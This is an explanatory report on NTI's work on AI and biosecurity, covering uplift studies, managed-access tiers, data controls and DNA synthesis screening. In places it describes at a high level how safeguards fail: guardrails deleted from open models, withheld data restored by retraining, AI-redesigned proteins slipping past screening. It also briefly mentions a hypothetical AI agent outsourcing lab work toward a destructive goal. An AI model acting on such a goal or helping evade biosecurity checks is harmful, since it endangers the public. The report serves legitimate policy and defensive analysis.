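# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's Work on AI and Biosecurity

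## What is NTI | bio, and how dangerous does it judge AI in biology to be?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats and, more recently, threats from emerging technology. The media owner Ted Turner and the former US senator Sam Nunn founded it in 2001, with Nunn as chief executive. Turner wanted to use some of his philanthropy to rid the world of nuclear weapons and, according to NTI, turned to Nunn, a fellow Georgian. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, succeeded Nunn as chief executive in 2017. Christine Wormuth, Secretary of the Army from 2021 to 2025, took over in November 2025, as NTI (2025) announced. The technology executive Ray Rothrock has since replaced Nunn as chair of the board.

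NTI | bio is the division responsible for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on biology, which began early in the organisation's history. In 2004 NTI paid for a study by the US National Academies that named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they start, and in 2018 it opened an initiative on the risks of new biotechnology, according to NTI's account of its first 25 years. Jake Jordan, a chemical engineer who launched the 2018 initiative and then spent years advising US government research agencies, returned in March 2026 to run the division. "We don't run a lab, and we don't serve as regulators," he told an interviewer for NTI (2026). The division writes reports, convenes experts and drafts practices for others to adopt, so its influence depends heavily on whether companies and governments accept its assessment of the danger.

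### From a chatbot's answer to a physical molecule

Two kinds of AI model matter here. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from human text. Anyone can use them, and they can explain technical subjects in ordinary words. Biological AI tools learn from DNA sequences, protein structures and similar data. Scientists use them to predict or design molecules, genomes or other biological systems. A typical task is to design a protein that binds to a particular target. The two kinds use some of the same methods. Because DNA is a long string of chemical letters, a model can learn to continue a DNA sequence much as a chatbot continues a sentence.

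Both produce only information. A design is a computer file until someone turns it into DNA, usually by ordering it from a company that makes DNA to specification. Many of those companies check the order and the customer first, a practice called DNA synthesis screening. Whoever receives the DNA still has to get it working in living cells and test whether it does what it was designed to do. Much of the disagreement over AI and biological weapons is about how hard these later steps are and whether AI makes them easier.

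### The 2023 assessment

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, October 2023) set out NTI's starting position, examining the main types of AI one at a time. Sarah Carter is a science policy consultant and Nicole Wheeler was then a fellow at the University of Birmingham; their three co-authors worked for NTI | bio. The five interviewed more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity, biology and governance, then took their preliminary findings to an online workshop in August 2023. They did not seek consensus among the experts, and the recommendations are the authors' alone. Fidelity Charitable, a US grant-making charity, supported the work. The outside reviewers came from the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, Serotiny, Gryphon Scientific and Google DeepMind. Some of them worked for companies that the recommendations would affect, though such people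 also knew the tools best.

Nearly all the interviewees worried that a malicious person with little training could use an LLM chatbot to learn which biological agents cause harm and where to look for materials and help. They disagreed about how much chatbots add to existing sources. Some thought a search engine or a video already offers as much, and pointed out that a novice cannot tell a chatbot's confident fabrications from facts. Others were more concerned about people with some training and laboratory experience, whom an LLM could help to learn a neighbouring field quickly. Most agreed that the LLMs of 2023 were unlikely to devise dangerous agents not already described in the literature.

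Few people had the expertise to use biological AI tools (which the 2023 report calls biodesign tools), but some experts thought the tools could eventually yield toxins or pathogens worse than those that evolve naturally. Carter and colleagues adapted a diagram from the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink to illustrate that LLMs may increase the number of people able to do harm, while future design tools may increase the maximum harm a single agent could do. The most mature tools designed individual proteins, so new toxins were a nearer concern than redesigned pathogens. Many interviewees also expected protein design tools to make DNA orders harder to screen in the near term.

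Few of them worried about automated science, meaning AI that plans or carries out steps of research. Those who did worry imagined an AI agent that pursues a destructive goal by outsourcing its laboratory work, or a state weapons programme that uses automation to work at larger scale.

Much of the 2023 report covers the obstacles to all this. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down, and the experts disagreed about how much of it an LLM could pass on. Designs also need testing. Specialists counted a protein design tool as successful if 20 to 50 percent of its designs met their criteria, and even those needed more work. A pathogen's behaviour is very hard to predict from its genetic sequence. Scientists had the genome of the COVID-19 virus early in the pandemic but could not work out from it how easily the virus would spread or how sick it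 would make people. Models that attempt such predictions have far more variables to fit than examples to learn from.

Carter and colleagues did not think any single measure would remove the risk, so they proposed three layers of defence. The first is guardrails on the models, from training an LLM to refuse certain requests to controlling who may use a tool. The second is checks at the point where a digital design becomes physical, especially on DNA orders. The third is pandemic preparedness (surveillance, vaccines, functioning health systems), which works whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and which AI can help improve. They focused mostly on guardrails because that layer had the fewest existing solutions, and they ended with six recommendations, including an international forum on AI and biology.

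### How the assessment has moved

NTI now updates its view every six months in its *AIxBio Horizon Scans* ("AIxBio" is its shorthand for the overlap between AI and the life sciences). Each scan combines published research with the views of roughly 10 to 20 experts. A working group of the AIxBio Global Forum, the international expert group that NTI | bio convenes, reviews the draft. The consultant Nikki Teran interviewed 21 experts for the first scan in late 2025.

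The biggest change concerns LLMs. In 2023, academics told NTI that chatbots lacked precision on technically sophisticated questions. Two years later, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outscored virologists on questions in the virologists' own areas. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult written problems about practical virology work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the test's makers as reporting that the leading model beat 94 percent of the experts. Teran added that several leading companies had concluded that their models, without safeguards, might be able to help a novice create a biological weapon, a much stronger claim than most of the 2023 interviewees were prepared to make.

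Biological AI tools have also advanced, though less decisively. The result that drew the most attention came from Evo, a model from the Arc Institute in California that can complete DNA sequences and, for some organisms with small genomes, write a whole genome. Its developers trained it further on a virus that infects bacteria, added prompts and filters specific to that virus, and generated 302 new versions, of which 16, or about 5 percent, were viable. In 2023 it was unclear when, if ever, AI could produce a working design as complex as a pathogen. Evo has now produced one, with considerable expert guidance, for a small and well-studied virus that does not infect people.

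The experts disagreed about genome models such as Evo, which some called revolutionary and others found underwhelming. Their disagreement reflects a dispute about whether the available data is good enough. Teran treats data as the main bottleneck because biological datasets are patchy, laboratories measure things in different ways, and the records over-represent a few well-studied organisms, so models do badly on anything unusual. One interviewee thought the data already sufficed and that "we just need something smart enough to connect the dots". If so, progress in general-purpose AI could bring quite sudden progress in biology. Otherwise, progress will be only as fast as people can run experiments. A test of models that predict the effects of viral mutations seems to support the view that data is the bottleneck, since narrow, purpose-built tools generally beat large general ones, but nobody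 had given the general models extra training on viral sequences first.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes progress up to 1 April 2026 as "incremental". A new open-source protein design tool ran about ten times faster than its predecessor, and coding agents let researchers operate biological software by giving general directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks, but the experts thought such laboratories could automate only particular workflows, not the full range of a human researcher's work. Private companies were increasingly keeping the most useful data to themselves, which may keep some capabilities away from bad actors but also makes those capabilities harder for outsiders to assess.

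Then, in April, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and NTI added a postscript headed "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities". Anthropic had written a new set of bioinformatics problems, and Mythos solved 30 percent of those that a panel of experts could not. The same document therefore describes both incremental change and step changes. These descriptions are compatible if the first applies to biological AI tools and the second to LLMs, which roughly matches the evidence.

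### Do LLMs make novices more capable?

Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. They do this because a model's high scores on a written test do not show that its users can do anything new. In its spring scan, NTI cites three uplift studies and calls them far more informative than ordinary tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest laboratory trial. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, studied only work done on a computer. In all three studies, the comparison group had the internet but no LLM.

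| Study | Participants | Work | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, assigned at random | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks, June to August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with LLMs, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 staff with no laboratory experience, assigned at random | One three-day laboratory procedure | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
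| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer-based problems, up to 13 hours for the longest | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 5% accuracy without LLMs, over 17% with them |

Hong and colleagues designed their tasks to model how a virus is produced from a known genetic sequence. They gave participants a goal and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The researchers had planned for about 40 percent of the LLM group and 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core sequence, but only nine of the 153 participants did. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

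The team therefore pooled all the tasks in a post hoc analysis and estimated that an LLM makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the LLM users found their models less helpful in week eight than in week two.

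Teran, introducing the spring scan, wrote that AI "does not yet significantly help novices" with hands-on laboratory work. This is accurate as a statement about statistical significance, but it is easy to misread as saying that AI gives no help, which the trial cannot show. The trial does make a large effect, of threefold or more, unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

The Los Alamos pilot is weak evidence either way. Its sample of ten people is too small, the scientists helped volunteers who got stuck, and the paper's total for the control group's two attempts does not match its description of them. The pilot's observations are more useful than its counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which the team tried with voice and video, kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix that, but its answers were so long that they slowed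 people down.

The effect is much larger on computer-based work. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. Novices with LLMs also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, including the virology test (28 percent against 22). On many of the tests, the models did even better on their own. The only problem set that showed no uplift was a long virology design task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which suggests that LLMs help novices partly by finding the right source.

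The study also found that 89.6 percent of the LLM users gave no indication that they had trouble getting past safeguards. Some of them may never have run into any, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds, but it gives little reason to think the safeguards were a serious barrier.

### The case for doubt, and the reply

A sceptic of AI biorisk can make a good argument that AI is strongest where a would-be attacker least needs help. Written tests measure knowledge, which was never what attackers lacked most. In the only sizeable trial in a real laboratory, people using some of the best models available, with filters off, finished no more often than people with a web browser. Design tools also depend on practical skill. The Evo team needed specialists, extra training and a laboratory to get 16 working viruses from 302 designs, all of a kind that infects bacteria. General genome models still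 do poorly on viral mutations, and no tool reliably predicts how a new pathogen would behave in people. Laboratory robots might one day replace skilled hands, but they still handle only particular workflows. The sceptic can add that model safeguards already often get in the way of legitimate research, according to NTI's own interviewees.

This is largely right as a description of novices in the summer of 2025, but it is harder to extend to other people and later models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40 percent of the LLM group never showed a model an image of their work. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone. Together, these findings suggest that novices left much of the available help unused, and people do get better at using tools.

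All three studies also predate the models released in 2026. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the LLMs were weakest at a DNA assembly task, where they often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a biology model open only to approved users. Its largest gains over GPT-5.4 were in this kind of work, according to NTI's spring scan. This is one more test score, but it does mean that the particular failure that held novices back in 2025 is a poor guide to what would hold them back now.

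The strongest reply seems to be that all three studies recruited beginners. The 2023 interviewees had already pointed to a different group, people with some scientific training who can handle equipment and recognise a wrong answer, and the companies now single out this group. According to NTI, Anthropic and OpenAI both judged that their April models give meaningful uplift to users with some technical background, but fall short of expert-level help towards a novel catastrophic weapon. Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk, with its safeguards in place, "very low but not negligible". The companies were assessing their own products, and they relied on evaluations rather than anything like an eight-week laboratory trial. But the three uplift studies provide no direct evidence about people with some training, for whom tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than for beginners.

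## How would NTI control who can use biological AI tools?

A company that runs a chatbot keeps the model on its own computers, so it can refuse requests or close accounts. Many biological AI tools instead come from academic groups that publish the code, the training data and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the tool, alter it and pass it on without the developer knowing. The tools also cannot refuse requests themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that they cannot assess a user's intent, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

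### Guardrails inside the tool

Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, looked for measures that developers could apply to the model itself, focusing on protein design tools. They interviewed more than 20 people and discussed the findings at a workshop in June 2024. They identified four options, none of which was ready to use.

Screening would work much like the checks on DNA orders. Software would compare a user's request, or the finished design, with a database of dangerous sequences, structures or functions, then block a match or pass it to a person. A large and scattered community of developers would need the database, which could itself help an attacker. Screening by function is also difficult because nobody can yet reliably predict what a molecule does from its sequence. Carter and colleagues suggested the more modest step of screening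 for whole families of sequences that perform the same harmful function.

Developers could also train a model to avoid certain designs. In adversarial training, the model learns to respond well to harmless inputs and to return nothing, or nonsense, for risky ones. In selective prediction, a separate part of the model learns from examples when to abstain. For both methods, someone must first specify what counts as dangerous. Experts have not agreed on a list, and writing one down creates the same hazard as the screening database.

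Signed design records would document how a design was made without changing the design itself. The tool would attach a certificate showing which software made the design, what data the user supplied, which algorithms ran and in what order. A cryptographic signature would authenticate the record. A DNA maker that received an order for an unfamiliar sequence could then use the certificate to judge what the customer was trying to do. The interviewees broadly liked this idea, partly because scientists would find the records useful for tracking and crediting designs. No one had yet tested whether a user could hide a harmful aim among many innocent specifications. NTI published a fuller proposal, by Douglas Densmore and colleagues, in August 2025.

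### Does leaving out dangerous data work?

The remaining option is to leave data on viruses and toxins out of training, in the hope that the model will be bad at designing them. Many interviewees doubted this would work. Developers build these models to do well on problems that were not in their training data, so a model might infer what was left out from data on related organisms. Removing data could also make the model worse at other tasks.

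The evidence in 2024 mostly supported the doubters. The developers of Evo, the genome model, had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (people, other animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. Evo still did well on many tasks beyond that data, but its developers had not tested it on the excluded viruses. The makers of OpenFold, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, tested generalisation directly. They withheld broad groups of protein shapes from training and found only a limited effect on how well the model predicted them. Carter and colleagues still recommended a pilot study, though they reported that many experts expected it to fail. One interviewee thought such work belonged in private or classified settings, because it could draw attention to ways of misusing tools that seem harmless.

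*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two later results that are more encouraging. ESM3, a protein model trained without viral proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks. Evo 2, trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, predicted the fitness of viruses that infect people poorly. These results may not contradict the OpenFold result. Pathogen proteins fold by the same rules as other proteins, so a model can learn those rules from other proteins, whereas a virus's success in a human host probably has fewer parallels in the rest of biology.

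The gap is also partly reversible. After some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, it got better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Leaving data out does seem to weaken a model, but someone with both the weights and the missing data can undo some of the effect.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data itself. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Levels 2 and 3 cover data from which a model could learn how viruses behave in animals and in people, such as what affects their spread. Level 4 covers data on virus variants that are more dangerous than the natural ones and belong to families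 that could cause a human pandemic. The checks on users get stricter at each level. Data at the top two levels would stay in a "trusted research environment", a secure system where scientists run their code and can take out only results that have been checked.

The rules would apply only to new data, since too much existing data is already public to recall. An independent US board would write them, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, and would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what viruses do matter more than their sequences alone. They acknowledge that this could be wrong, citing the viruses designed with Evo, which relied on sequence data. If general models can learn enough from sequences, the levels will need revision.

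### The managed access framework

Any guardrail is fragile in an open model. Carter and colleagues warned that a user could disable some guardrails by deleting a few lines of code. They concluded that guardrails would need managed access, where only people who pass certain checks can use a tool, and called for a written framework. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) provides one.

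Carter and Greg Butchello, a programme officer at NTI | bio, began with six case studies of organisations that had restricted access to something or were considering it. None had a standard way of judging risk. One US national laboratory set up its own panel of experts, while a small foundation removed known pathogen and toxin sequences from its datasets by hand. Small organisations worried about paying for lawyers and computing, which the national laboratories could afford. Another laboratory, which had a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, found it easy to restrict access because its government sponsor told it to, but then had trouble finding journals that would publish the results. Carter and Butchello interviewed 15 more people about a first version of the framework and took a full draft to a workshop in September 2025.

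The framework bases its checks on how risky the tool is and how much of it the user receives. A user can download the full model or reach it through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on its host's computers. Through an API, the host can monitor how people use the model and keep its guardrails in place, so API access requires the same checks as a download or lighter ones.

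| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs versions of a gene-therapy virus able to evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
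| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experiments on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

To choose a level, developers first ask how much their tool could help with a list of possible misuses. They then consider three factors that may raise the level: the use of new experimental data instead of public data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature (especially if laboratory tests show that they work), and the ability to handle many kinds of organism. No formula combines these factors, and the resulting level can be debatable. For example, Evo fitted the level 2 description when it first appeared. Its developers have since used it to make working viruses in the laboratory, which is a reason to raise its level under the framework's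 criteria, but how far is a matter of judgement.

The checks on users build on one another. An "identifiable, legitimate" user has a working email address or phone number and some link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user must also give stronger proof of identity and show that they belong to the scientific community. To show that they have a specific project, the user needs evidence such as a grant document or a colleague who can confirm the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the way DNA makers screen their customers. Even their level 4 checks are lighter than those for an order of DNA that resembles a pathogen's, which often needs a biosafety officer's signature.

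### One model, two ways in

The gene-therapy example at level 3 clarifies the difference between the two routes. Doctors use adeno-associated virus to carry genes into patients, but a patient's existing immunity can interfere, so a model that designs versions of the virus that evade this immunity has an obvious medical use. The same ability would be alarming in a more dangerous virus. Carter and Butchello rate the model as medium risk and note that it is unlikely to work for other viruses.

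Suppose a scientist at a small biotechnology company wants a model's weights. She gives her company email address, and the developer confirms that the company exists and has a relevant mission. She then joins a video call or shows a government identity document, and points to her publications or conference talks. She completes a training module on misuse, if one is available, and explains why she needs the model. Finally, she clicks to accept, or perhaps signs, a licence that forbids her to share the model.

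A user who only wants to use the API has to give an email address and company affiliation, but no further proof of identity or reason for wanting access. In return, the host can count the user's requests, look for odd patterns and ask for more information if the user becomes an unusually heavy one. Some of the people consulted thought a host could bring in law enforcement when the evidence warranted it.

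The lighter route does little to stop the people who worry the AI companies most, those with some scientific training. They may well have a university email address, which is nearly all the API requires at level 3. Monitoring would have to catch them, but Carter and Butchello concede that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. The level 4 checks would be harder to pass, since someone at the institution may have to vouch for the project.

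### Can restrictions last?

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is the best-known example of tiered access to a biological tool. When *Nature* published the work in May 2024 without its code, many academics objected that other scientists could not check or build on it. Google DeepMind promised to release more, and did so in November 2024. Anyone can now use a version through a web server, and academics and other noncommercial users can also download the weights.

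Before the end of that year, a rival model called Boltz-1 had made the remaining restriction much less important. PhD students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it in four months, according to the MIT Jameel Clinic, the research centre where they worked. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues report that it matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy. They released the code, weights and data under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, use and modify them. MIT News covered the release in December 2024, seven months after the *Nature* paper.

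Boltz-1 raises serious doubts about any plan that relies on withholding weights, but it doesn't directly test NTI's framework, because tools that predict how molecules fit together are close to Carter and Butchello's level 1 example, which they would leave open to everyone. They write that a competent person with enough computing power can rebuild an equivalent model if the code and data are public, but that controlling private data can also control the model. Restriction is therefore more promising at level 4, where the example depends on new experiments, than for tools built on public databases.

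AI agents may shrink that advantage. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that agents could weaken safeguards based on restricted access. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), coding agents rebuilt some, but not all, functions of published biological tools when researchers supplied the training resources. Both are reasons to put more weight on controlling the data relative to controlling the finished tool.

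Many of the tools that cause most concern have also already been released. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe published a risk index in September 2025. They found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced by what misuse each could assist and how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "red", or of high concern, 15 as "amber", or needing individual follow-up, and the other 29 as needing no immediate action. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the red tools are open source and that the full set of tools comes from 76 countries.

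The index supports NTI's view that most tools need little or no restriction. It also means that managed access comes too late for many current tools, because developers cannot recall an open model. However, the index and NTI's framework are not independent, since NTI adapted its list of misuses from the index, and Toby Webster and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the index, gave feedback on the framework. RAND is now building a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools, which would help with the lack of guidance, a recurring problem in NTI's case studies.

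### Who pays, who gets in and who must comply

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at established, wealthy institutions. Carter and Butchello acknowledge this and mention the Global South in particular. They propose flexible criteria that would accept a "reasonable explanation" in place of a publication record, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. Flexible criteria are fairer, but an impostor can easily invent a plausible explanation. Their stronger argument is that open models are of little use to scientists who lack the computers or skill to run them, so a well-designed, cheap API could reach more scientists than open weights do.

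Hosting a tool behind an API costs its developer more as use grows, and academic groups receive little or no money to maintain finished projects. Open release keeps a tool available after the grant has ended and the students have left. NTI wants funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms where existing ones are inadequate. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools. When NTI launched the framework, it said it would explore building a shared platform with technical partners. A platform would also need its users' trust. Interviewees thought some foreign scientists would avoid one run by the US government, and one interviewee said researchers might hesitate to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

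Funding alone may not change academic habits. In the commentary *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees praises the framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. These committees took years to start rewarding open-source software, and most would give no similar credit for a restricted release. NTI addresses its recommendations to funders, developers and platforms, not to the universities that decide promotions.

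The framework is voluntary. Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI | bio, said at the framework's launch that developers "want to do the right thing". By late 2024, 175 developers and research leaders had signed a statement on responsible protein design, which is some evidence for this. But a voluntary system can fail if just one capable group publishes an equivalent tool. NTI says funders and governments should create incentives as the framework becomes more common, but does not specify when.

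*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further. It calls for binding federal rules for advanced AI models above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability, along with stricter controls on access to high-risk datasets. It would pair these requirements with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from liability. This support for mandatory rules comes from outside NTI, although Ernest Moniz, NTI's former chief executive, advised the project. A threshold based on computing power could miss many biological AI tools because, as Zakaria notes, developers can build many of them with modest computing resources and open data.

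## How did NTI's work on DNA orders lead to IBBIS, and can screening catch AI-made designs?

Checks on DNA orders can still prevent misuse after someone has downloaded a design tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was working on these checks more than three years before its 2023 report on AI and biology.

### How a company checks an order

To order DNA, a scientist enters the sequence on the company's website, along with a name, an institution and a delivery address. Software then checks whether the sequence resembles any in databases of DNA from known pathogens and toxins, a method called homology-based screening. If it finds nothing similar, the company makes the DNA and ships it. If it finds something similar, an employee has to judge whether the resemblance matters. Often it doesn't, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.

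The company also checks the customer. The US health department's guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, focuses on "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It recommends that companies verify the legitimacy of everyone who will receive such a sequence, including the end user, and that all parties keep records of the transfer. A virologist at a university with a biosafety office can usually satisfy these checks, but a stranger with a home address may not, in which case the company can refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

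Benchtop synthesisers make screening harder because they print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The guidance recommends that manufacturers verify who buys the machines and identify sequences of concern before a machine prints them.

Companies began screening DNA orders without any law requiring it. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software for DNA makers to use voluntarily. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, developed a common protocol for checking both sequences and customers. Governments mostly followed with advice. As late as 2024, Wheeler and colleagues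 wrote in *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* that no country legally required screening.

Voluntary screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage. DNA can cost as little as 7 to 9 cents per base pair (one "letter" of the double strand), according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), so a gene of 1,000 base pairs may bring in only $70 to $90. An hour of a specialist's time on a flagged order could use up much of that. Good software reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grew out of NTI's work, puts its own tool's false-positive rate at under 2 percent for engineered sequences in a 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, *Continued development of Commec, IBBIS's open source DNA screening tool*. At that rate, a company that makes 10,000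 such sequences a month could still have up to 200 false alarms to review. Customer checks also add delay, and an impatient customer can go to a rival that skips them.

Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, says the vast majority of companies are good actors but some are not, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group ARI.

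### From a joint report to a Swiss foundation

NTI tried to reduce the cost of screening by making a good tool free. In January 2020 it published a joint report with the World Economic Forum calling for a global framework to keep DNA synthesis safe, secure and accessible. The two organisations then convened a Technical Consortium of experts from industry, academia, government and civil society to develop the tool, called the Common Mechanism. NTI describes the goal as giving every DNA provider access to screening tools, to make checks on sequences and customers cheaper and more efficient. NTI | bio wrote the software with the consortium's help. The plan also included guidelines for customer screening and work with the makers of benchtop machines.

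The software needed a permanent owner. NTI's *Common Mechanism for DNA Synthesis Screening* (2022) presented IBBIS as an "international home" for the tool, with a wider mission to strengthen biosecurity norms. A foreign DNA maker might well prefer to get security software from a neutral body rather than a Washington nonprofit then run by a former US energy secretary. NTI planned to launch IBBIS in late 2022, but it didn't become an independent Swiss foundation until 2023. The Common Mechanism followed in May 2024, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding gene synthesis*.

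Piers Millett, who previously worked at the synthetic biology organisation iGEM and at the Future of Humanity Institute, runs IBBIS. IBBIS maintains the Common Mechanism (now usually "Commec"), helps write technical standards, advises governments and publishes resources for customer screening. In its appeal on Manifund, it says that companies in the United States, the European Union and China use Commec, and names Dynegene, a large DNA maker, and SIAT, which has an automated laboratory. Because Commec's code and databases are open, researchers who test AI models for biological risk also use it, including teams inside leading AI companies. Version 2.0, released in July 2026, screens about 100 times faster than before, and its download is one hundredth the size. IBBIS has also begun sending refurbished computers with the software installed to companies with little computing power. When it wrote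 the appeal, it had shipped one and had five more requests.

IBBIS's appeal for money has reason to present Commec favorably, but it also shows how precarious the project is. IBBIS has paid for Commec out of a general grant it received at its founding and has never had funding specifically for the software. It asked for between $206,000 and $420,500 for another year's work, with the smallest amount enough to keep one full-time developer. It warned that without new money the project would go into maintenance mode in November 2026. The lack of dedicated funding is odd for a tool that IBBIS describes as one of only two free, actively maintained options, alongside SecureDNA.

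According to the appeal, companies do not rush to adopt a tool just because it is free. IBBIS has hired someone to promote adoption, with funding for six months. Tessa Alexanian, who led Commec from 2024 to 2026, is moving to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out its targets for 2030: more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. The second target is harder to meet with free software alone, because the software has to keep up with AI-made designs.

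### Why AI-designed proteins are harder to recognise

Much of the DNA that worries screeners encodes proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Natural proteins that do the same job often descend from a common ancestor, so their sequences remain similar. Homology-based screening relies on this similarity. A protein design tool can propose a chain that should behave much like a natural protein but has a less similar sequence, so a comparison with known sequences may miss it. Many of the experts NTI interviewed in 2023 expected this problem in the near term.

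In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), a team led by Microsoft tested whether the screening tools that DNA makers use can catch AI-made designs. The team used open-source design software to create variants of proteins of concern, and the tools did not reliably flag them. Before publishing, the team worked with the people responsible for the tools to write and deploy updates, which greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their original function.

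The improvement is real, but the researchers acknowledged that it is incomplete, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity in light of the possibility*. IBBIS, which took part in the project, now says that its own tool, Commec, catches more than 97 percent of AI-redesigned proteins, with a false-positive rate below 0.5 percent on AI-redesigned sequences. IBBIS measured only Commec, so the results are little help in judging a company that uses other software or none.

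A missed sequence is also far from being a usable weapon, partly because redesign can easily ruin a protein, so the researchers concentrated on variants likely to retain their function. But the updates address altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. A harmful protein with no close natural counterpart would be harder to detect, because there would be no obvious original to compare it with. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as saying that current tools might not detect novel AI-designed sequences of concern.

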